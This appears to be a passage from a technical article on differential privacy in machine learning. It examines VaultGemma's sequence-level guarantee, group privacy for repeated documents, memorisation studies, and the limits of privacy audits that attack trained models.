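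Capping adds little padding here because the batches are so large. In the MNIST run, batches average 600 examples, so keeping the added delta at 1% of 10⁻⁵ would require a cap about 29% above the average. More than a fifth of an average batch would then be padding.

The theorem's bound is also pessimistic, because it counts any overflow as a complete failure of privacy. Ganesh (2025), in *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling*, treats an overflowing step as an ordinary noisy step in which one record can have twice the usual effect. His analysis requires the program to choose the dropped records at random, whereas the theorem of Chua and colleagues allows any choice. When neighbours differ by adding or removing a record, his analysis gives the known exact guarantee for plain Poisson sampling if batches never overflow, and the known exact guarantee for fixed-size batches,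 with its doubled sensitivity, if they always do.

Ganesh's result makes the 1% cap look much less dangerous. Ann's record can affect an overflowing batch only if Poisson sampling picked it for that batch, which has a chance of about 1 in 20,000. Multiplying the added delta by this probability reduces it from 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ to between 1 × 10⁻¹¹ and 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or 10 to 15% of the stated δ. This is a rough upper bound derived from his theorem. His full method, now part of Google's accounting library, would give a tighter one.

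### A sequence is not a document

VaultGemma's guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues split long documents into several sequences and packed short documents together, so one sequence may hold only part of a long article, or a short email along with other texts.

They also sampled documents from higher-quality sources more often. A document could appear in the training mixture up to seven times, although for most sources the figure was below three. Each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee.

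The protection is very strong for text that appears in only one sequence. Suppose that sequence contains a long random password. A model trained without the sequence would have practically no chance of producing the password. By the definition of differential privacy, a model trained with the sequence produces the password with probability at most e² times that chance, plus 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The protection is weaker for something the model might have guessed anyway. Sinha and McKenna write that if a fact occurs in a single sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact". That slightly overstates the protection at ε = 2. If a model trained without the sequence would give a certain answer 10% of the time, the guarantee allows training with the sequence to raise that to up to 74%. They also say that the model can learn facts that many sequences contain, and that protecting users rather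 than sequences would be better where it is clear which data belong to whom.

To see what happens to a document with k copies, remove the copies one at a time. Let D₀ be the full dataset, D₁ the dataset with one copy zeroed out, and so on down to D_k, which has none. The first two steps give

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ

≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + e^ε · δ + δ.

Each further step multiplies everything so far by e^ε and adds another δ. After k steps, the first term has the factor e^(kε), and the deltas form a geometric series:

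δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

Steinke and Steinke (2025), in *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics*, give the group rule in the same form. A common simpler version uses δ · k · e^(kε), which for seven copies is 45 times larger. For VaultGemma, the rule gives:

| Sequences in the group (k) | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 4 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3 | 6 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
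| 7 | 14 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 12 | 24 | 0.46 |

At k = 7, the odds can change by a factor of 1.2 million, and δ is nearly 200,000 times the published value. If a billion documents each had seven copies, multiplying a billion by this larger δ would give about 21,000. At k = 13, the formula gives a δ above 1, so it guarantees nothing. A document that fills two sequences and enters the mixture seven times has k = 14.

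### A tighter guarantee for repeated documents

These numbers overstate how exposed a repeated document is, because the rule uses only the (ε, δ) pair and not the fact that the noise is Gaussian.

Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, shows how to calculate the guarantee directly. Each of the k copies enters a batch independently with probability q, so the number of copies in a batch follows a binomial distribution. In the worst case, all the copies have the same gradient at full clipped length, so j copies shift the sum by j clipping lengths. At each step, the attacker must therefore distinguish a Gaussian centred at 0 from a mixture of Gaussians centred at 0, 1, 2 and so on, weighted by the binomial probabilities. A numerical accountant then combines the T steps as usual. Ganesh proves that the result is exact for an attacker who sees the model's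 weights after every step.

The direct method also avoids a numerical problem. To certify δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for seven copies through the group rule, the accountant would need a delta below 10⁻¹⁵ for a single sequence, far below the level at which floating-point errors dominate. In one of Ganesh's examples, with 2,000 steps, q = 0.01 and σ = 1, TensorFlow's privacy tool used the group rule and reported an infinite ε for any group of nine or more.

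For VaultGemma, the direct calculation requires σ, T and q. Because q depends on n, an outsider can only estimate the result. Taking n as either 9.8 or 12.7 billion and ignoring the cap gives an ε of roughly 6 to 7 for seven copies at the published δ. This is much better than ε = 14 at a δ of 2 × 10⁻⁵, but the guarantee is still weak because it lets the odds change by a factor of several hundred.

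The direct result is so much better because even a repeated document rarely appears in any given batch. The chance that two of its seven copies land in the same batch is well under 1% over the whole run.

Google could easily publish an exact figure. *JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) lists both capped batches and groups among the cases Google's library can account for. Readers would learn much more about the privacy of documents from a table of ε for two, three and seven copies than from the sequence-level (ε, δ) pair.

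### Does the model repeat its training data?

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues also tested whether VaultGemma had memorised its training text. They took about a million samples from across the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They counted an identical continuation as exact memorisation, and one within 10% of the original by edit distance as approximate memorisation. They detected neither in VaultGemma, but they did detect memorisation in every non-private Gemma model in their comparison.

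This is good evidence that VaultGemma rarely reproduces ordinary training text, but it can't be used to check δ. An algorithm that published each sequence with probability 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ would have about one chance in 9,000 of publishing any of the million that Google tested. Even finding no memorised sequences in a million random samples would only show, with 95% confidence, that the memorisation rate is below about three in a million, which would still allow about 38,000 memorised sequences among the 12.7 billion.

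A random sample also contains few of the heavily repeated passages that models are most likely to memorise. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, looked for those instead. They used 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text, and whose first 50 tokens have only one continuation there. The results for a single attempt were:

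| Model | Exact match | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% |

VaultGemma's exact rate rose to 9.8% with five attempts per passage. The rate fell to 4.3% when the model had to continue for 75 tokens instead of 50.

These results don't contradict the guarantee, as Diwan and colleagues acknowledge, because it covers single sequences and popular passages can appear in many. In one of their examples, VaultGemma received the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of 40 random-looking characters, and correctly produced the other 20, which nobody could guess. By the group rule, the chance of the model learning the hash would be below one half if it appeared in 12 or fewer training sequences. Since the model learned it so reliably, the hash almost certainly appeared in 13 or more.

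It is harder to say how much of the difference between the models comes from private training. VaultGemma's exact rate is about 30% below those of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, but the Llama model had different training data and Gemma 2 2B is twice as large. VaultGemma is also generally weaker, and may complete fewer passages for that reason alone. A non-private model with the same size and data would be a better comparison. Diwan and colleagues also don't know how often each passage occurs in Google's training mixture, as opposed to the Pile.

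They also sent the model 200 short prompts such as "Email address of" followed by a common first name. Two answers contained details of real people that they could confirm online. They do not call this proof of memorisation, because they could not check the training data.

### The same comparison for other training runs

VaultGemma's δ is by far the smallest in the table below, but its nδ is the largest:

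| Run | Protected record | n | ε | δ | nδ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 2025 | sequence of 1,024 tokens | 12.7 billion (estimate) | 2.0 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier, *End-to-End Differential Privacy*, 2026 | image | 50,000 | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 |
| Criteo ad model, Chua and colleagues, 2024 | ad shown to a user | 37 million | 5 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 |
| Reddit language model, McMahan and colleagues, 2017 | everything one user wrote | 763,430 | 4.6 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.0008 |

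The first three runs all have a δ close to 1/n, although their deltas differ by a factor of about 90,000. Only the Reddit model has a δ well below 1/n. Its guarantee also protects a whole user, so it covers someone who wrote many posts without a group rule. Its ε is more than twice VaultGemma's, but VaultGemma's generic guarantee for three sequences, with an ε of 6, is weaker than the Reddit model's guarantee for a user.

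Some researchers still use 10⁻⁵ by default. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) uses part of the privacy budget to choose which public texts a language model trains on before private fine-tuning. It tests this method on emails from the company Enron and on OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, with δ = 10⁻⁵ for both. That value keeps nδ below 1 only if the fine-tuning set has fewer than 100,000 records.

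## Testing a claimed guarantee by attacking the model

A privacy proof applies to an algorithm on paper, and the program that trains the model may differ from it, for example by shuffling the data into batches when the proof assumes that each batch is sampled at random. A privacy audit tests the program itself. The auditor trains some models with a planted record and some without it, attacks each model to guess whether it was trained on the record, and uses the error rates to calculate a lower limit on ε. If that limit is above the claimed ε, the proof or the code contains a mistake.

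Audits are good at catching a badly wrong ε, but they can't confirm that δ is small enough for a large dataset. Figures without a cited source come from the formulas.

### From error rates to a lower limit on epsilon

Let S be the set of models for which the attack answers "yes, the record was there". The chance of a yes is the attack's true positive rate (TPR) with the record and its false positive rate (FPR) without it. Differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, so

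ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

Swapping the two datasets gives a similar limit from the attack's "no" answers.

The auditor can only estimate the two rates, so a careful audit uses a lower confidence limit for the TPR and an upper one for the FPR. These are usually Clopper-Pearson limits, which remain valid for small counts. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) explain in *Debugging Differential Privacy* what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose the attack gives a positive result for one of 50,000 models trained with the record and for none of those trained without it. The estimated TPR of 2 × 10⁻⁵ is above a δ of 10⁻⁵ and the estimated FPR is zero, so the formula gives an infinite ε. But the 95% lower limit on the TPR is only about 10⁻⁶, which is below δ, so the result is no evidence against the guarantee.

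### A published guarantee that failed its audit

Tramèr and colleagues audited Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD that clips the signals passing through each layer instead of each example's finished gradient. Its code trained an MNIST classifier to 98.9% accuracy with a claimed ε of 0.21 at δ = 10⁻⁵. That accuracy was suspiciously high for such a small ε, since a 2026 comparison still lists ordinary DP-SGD at 98.6% for ε = 8.

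The planted record was a mislabelled test image with a checkerboard pattern in one corner. The team tried 25 images and kept the one that gave the strongest attack. They trained 2,000 more models to choose a threshold for the attack, which says yes when the model's loss on the planted image is below 2.64. They then discarded all these models and trained 200,000 new ones for the audit:

| Training data | Models | "Yes" answers | Confidence limit |
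|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST with the planted image | 100,000 | 4,922 | at least 4,491 |
| MNIST alone | 100,000 | 174 | at most 274 |

The formula gives ln((0.04491 − 0.00001)/0.00274), so ε is at least 2.79, thirteen times the claimed value. The probability that chance alone explains this is below 10⁻¹⁰.

The same counts also refute the claimed δ. With ε fixed at 0.21, δ must be at least 0.04491 − e^0.21 × 0.00274, or about 0.04, which is 4,000 times the claim. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) uses both tests and treats failing either as evidence of a violation. If the developers had claimed a δ of 10⁻¹⁰ instead of 10⁻⁵, the lower limit on ε would have changed by only 0.0002, so the audit can't distinguish between two small deltas, even though it shows that the guarantee is false.

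The cause was a coding error. The training loss is an average over the batch, so each example's signal is already divided by the batch size of 4,096 before clipping. The code clipped this smaller signal to the full limit, then also divided the sensitivity by 4,096, which made the noise 4,096 times too weak. The method's developers accepted the finding and began adding the missing noise. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier, very similar mistakes.

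They estimate that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claimed ε with 99% confidence, so checking a new method on MNIST takes little compute.

### How many runs a small delta requires

Suppose a training program has a fault that publishes the planted record with probability δ. The chance of missing it in N runs is (1 − δ)^N, which falls to 5% when N is about 3/δ. An auditor who trained 100,000 models, as many as Tramèr and colleagues trained with the planted image, would still miss a fault of probability 10⁻⁵ more than a third of the time.

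This is also the easy case, because nobody could mistake a published record for anything else. If the fault only shifts the probability of an ordinary output by δ, the auditor has to measure that probability to within δ. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, find that verifying an (ε, δ) guarantee without inside knowledge of the algorithm takes about 1/δ² runs on each dataset. The table includes the time needed at the speed Tramèr and colleagues report, two MNIST models a minute on one processor:

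| δ | Runs to see an obvious fault (3/δ) | Time on one processor | Runs for a subtle fault (1/δ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 104 days | 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 29 years | 10¹⁴ |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 30 billion | 28,500 years | 10²⁰ |

The last row is roughly the δ that Google states for VaultGemma, and nobody is going to train a language model 30 billion times.

Gilbert and McMillan prove that this difficulty is inherent in the problem. If a test can verify a guarantee in a given number of runs, it can also tell two neighbouring datasets apart in that many runs for any algorithm that clearly violates the guarantee, so a guarantee that can be verified in few runs is weak.

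Planting many records in each run makes some faults easier to detect. If the program publishes each record independently with probability 10⁻¹⁰, planting 100,000 records reduces the number of runs needed from 30 billion to 300,000. But the extra records don't help if the program publishes either the whole dataset or nothing, and an auditor cannot know in advance which fault to look for.

### Auditing with a single training run

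Training even a few hundred large models takes too much compute. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes an audit that needs only one. The auditor prepares m records and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor scores every record, guesses that the highest-scoring records were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and abstains on the rest.

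Under pure ε-differential privacy, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), regardless of whether the others are right. So r guesses can do no better than r rounds of randomised response, and too many correct guesses refute the claimed ε.

A δ above zero complicates this because some outputs may give records away. The proof has to allow for as many as 2mδ extra correct guesses on average. Let f(v) be the chance of at least v true answers in r rounds of randomised response. The chance of at least v correct guesses is then at most

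f(v) + 2mδ · max of (f(v − i) − f(v))/i, for i from 1 to m.

The second term is never more than 2mδ:

| Planted records (m) | 2mδ at δ = 10⁻⁵ | 2mδ at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.000001 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 0.00002 |
| 1 billion | 20,000 | 0.2 |

For 95% confidence, the whole expression must be at most 0.05. If the auditor randomises the entire dataset, m equals n and the ceiling is 2nδ, so a δ that is too large for the dataset can also weaken the audit.

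The actual term is usually well below the ceiling, but it can still greatly weaken an audit's result. In one of Steinke and colleagues' examples, 100,000 records each receive Gaussian noise, with an exact ε of 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The best audit makes 1,510 guesses, of which 1,439 are correct, and certifies an ε of only 2.675. At that ε, the formula gives an f(v) of about 0.002 and a delta term of about 0.047, which is nearly all of the permitted 5%.

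A smaller δ doesn't close the gap between the certified ε and the exact ε. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰ the extra term is negligible, but the same guesses certify an ε of only about 2.8, while the exact ε rises to about 6.5.

Steinke and colleagues trace the problem to algorithms whose failures are concentrated in a small fraction of runs. They construct one that behaves normally in 95% of runs and reveals extra answers in the other 5%. In the bad runs, δ is in effect multiplied by m/(0.05r), about 1,300 in this example. Adding Gaussian noise to separate records does not concentrate failures in this way, but Steinke and colleagues see no obvious general way to exclude such behaviour from the proof.

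They also audited DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 at δ = 10⁻⁵, with 5,000 planted records among 50,000. The attacker saw every step of training and chose the planted records' gradients. For proved ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit found lower limits on ε of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At ε = 8, planting the records reduced accuracy from 78% to 76%. They got these limits from one training run, which is impressive, but they tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, which they acknowledge lowers the real confidence level.

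*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that the method is not tight for Gaussian noise even with carefully chosen settings. Delta is a much bigger problem in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), which adapts this kind of test to methods for removing records' influence from a trained model. Its proof multiplies δ by the number of ways to sort the records into "in", "out" and "abstain". For 4,500 records with 2,000 or 3,000 guesses, that number has more than 1,900 digits, so even a δ of 10⁻¹⁰ makes the test useless.

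### What the attacker can see and plant

The usual proof for DP-SGD covers an attacker who sees the model after every step and can give the planted record any gradient. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) reports tight estimates of privacy leakage on standard datasets. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that audits have come within about 30% of the proved ε under a broad range of assumptions, including some where the attacker sees only the final model.

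Modi and colleagues mostly study a weaker and more realistic attacker, who plants an ordinary input and sees only the final model. They propose a filter to make this attack harder. After each epoch, it removes the five images with the largest gradients in each class, which adds up to 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10 over 100 epochs. The size of an image's gradient depends only on that image and on the model, which is already private, so two neighbouring datasets remain neighbours after filtering and the proved ε and δ stay the same.

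For a proved ε of 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵, with 200 models trained with the planted image and 200 without, they measured these values of ε:

| Planted image | MNIST | MNIST, filtered | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered to fool the model | 3.03 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Wrong label | 2.45 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Along the direction in which the data vary least | 3.46 | 0 | 2.93 | 0 |

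The filter defeats these attacks and lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points or less in all but one of the 25 main comparisons. It also tends to remove unusual people's data. In a coloured version of MNIST where 0.5% of each class had the less common colour, it removed every one of those images.

A measured ε of zero does not mean that the model is perfectly private. Modi and colleagues broke their own filter with a stronger attacker who controls gradients and knows the filter's settings. The attacker plants 500 records that pull the model one way and 600 weaker ones that pull it back. The filter removes the 500, leaving nothing to cancel the other 600. The measured ε for the whole group is 4.43 without the filter and 27.26 with it. This shows that filtering can make some attacks easier, but it doesn't contradict the proved ε of 10, which covers one record. Modi and colleagues failed to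 reproduce the attack with ordinary inputs.

### Why reported audit results are often too high

The measured values above, like many in this field, depend on two shortcuts that Modi and colleagues openly describe. One is to choose the attack's threshold and measure its error rates on the same models. The other is to assume that the trade-off between the attacker's errors has the shape it would have for a single Gaussian release. Here is what happens to their MNIST result for a blank planted image, without the filter and again with a proved ε of 10, when they drop one or both:

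| How they calculate ε | 400 models | 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts | 3.71 | 4.01 |
| Gaussian shape, separate models for the threshold | 1.58 | 2.31 |
| Clopper-Pearson limits, same models for the threshold | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| Clopper-Pearson limits, separate models for the threshold | 0.18 | 0.89 |

Only the last row is a valid 95% lower limit. With 400 models, it is about a twentieth of the headline figure.

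Using the same models to choose a threshold and to calculate the lower limit on ε is a mistake, because the threshold that gives the best result does so partly by luck. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, recalculated earlier audits and found that uncorrected limits exceeded the true ε up to four times as often as their stated confidence allowed. Valid methods gave limits 5% to 93% lower. The bias had gone unnoticed because most audits were so loose that even an inflated limit stayed below the proved ε. One-run audits have the same problem when the auditor picks the number of guesses after seeing the results.

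The Gaussian assumption matters more for δ. It lets an auditor estimate the noise from common errors and then calculate δ at any ε, however small. But the auditor is then assuming the tail of the privacy loss, not measuring it. Modi and colleagues prove that the Gaussian shape can be wrong for Poisson sampling, and also when the attacker sees only the final model. A program that trained normally but leaked a record once in a billion runs would produce almost exactly the same error rates as a correct one.

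Without the assumption, the number of models limits the ε that the audit can certify. A perfect attack on k models of each kind certifies at most about ln(k/3), which is 4.2 for 200 of each kind. Certifying an ε of 10 would take about 66,000 models of each kind. The ε of 27.26 for the attack on the filter therefore comes mostly from the assumed shape. With half the models set aside to choose the threshold, the valid limit is 3.49, which is the maximum for a perfect attack on 100 models of each kind.

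Delta has almost no effect on these calculations. Modi and colleagues calculate that for an attack with about 11 true positives, a δ of 10⁻⁵ starts to affect the result only at around a million models. By the same reasoning, a δ of 10⁻¹⁰ would start to affect it only at about 100 billion models.

Testing parts of the program separately takes much less computation. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) runs each private component of a library on fixed inputs, estimates its privacy loss distribution, and combines the results with a numerical accountant. A noise generator that produces a million samples a second could make 30 billion in about eight hours, enough to catch an obvious fault of probability 10⁻¹⁰. But if the fault probability is 10⁻¹⁰ over a whole training run of 100,000 steps, it is only 10⁻¹⁵ per step, and finding a fault that rare would take about 95 years at the same speed.
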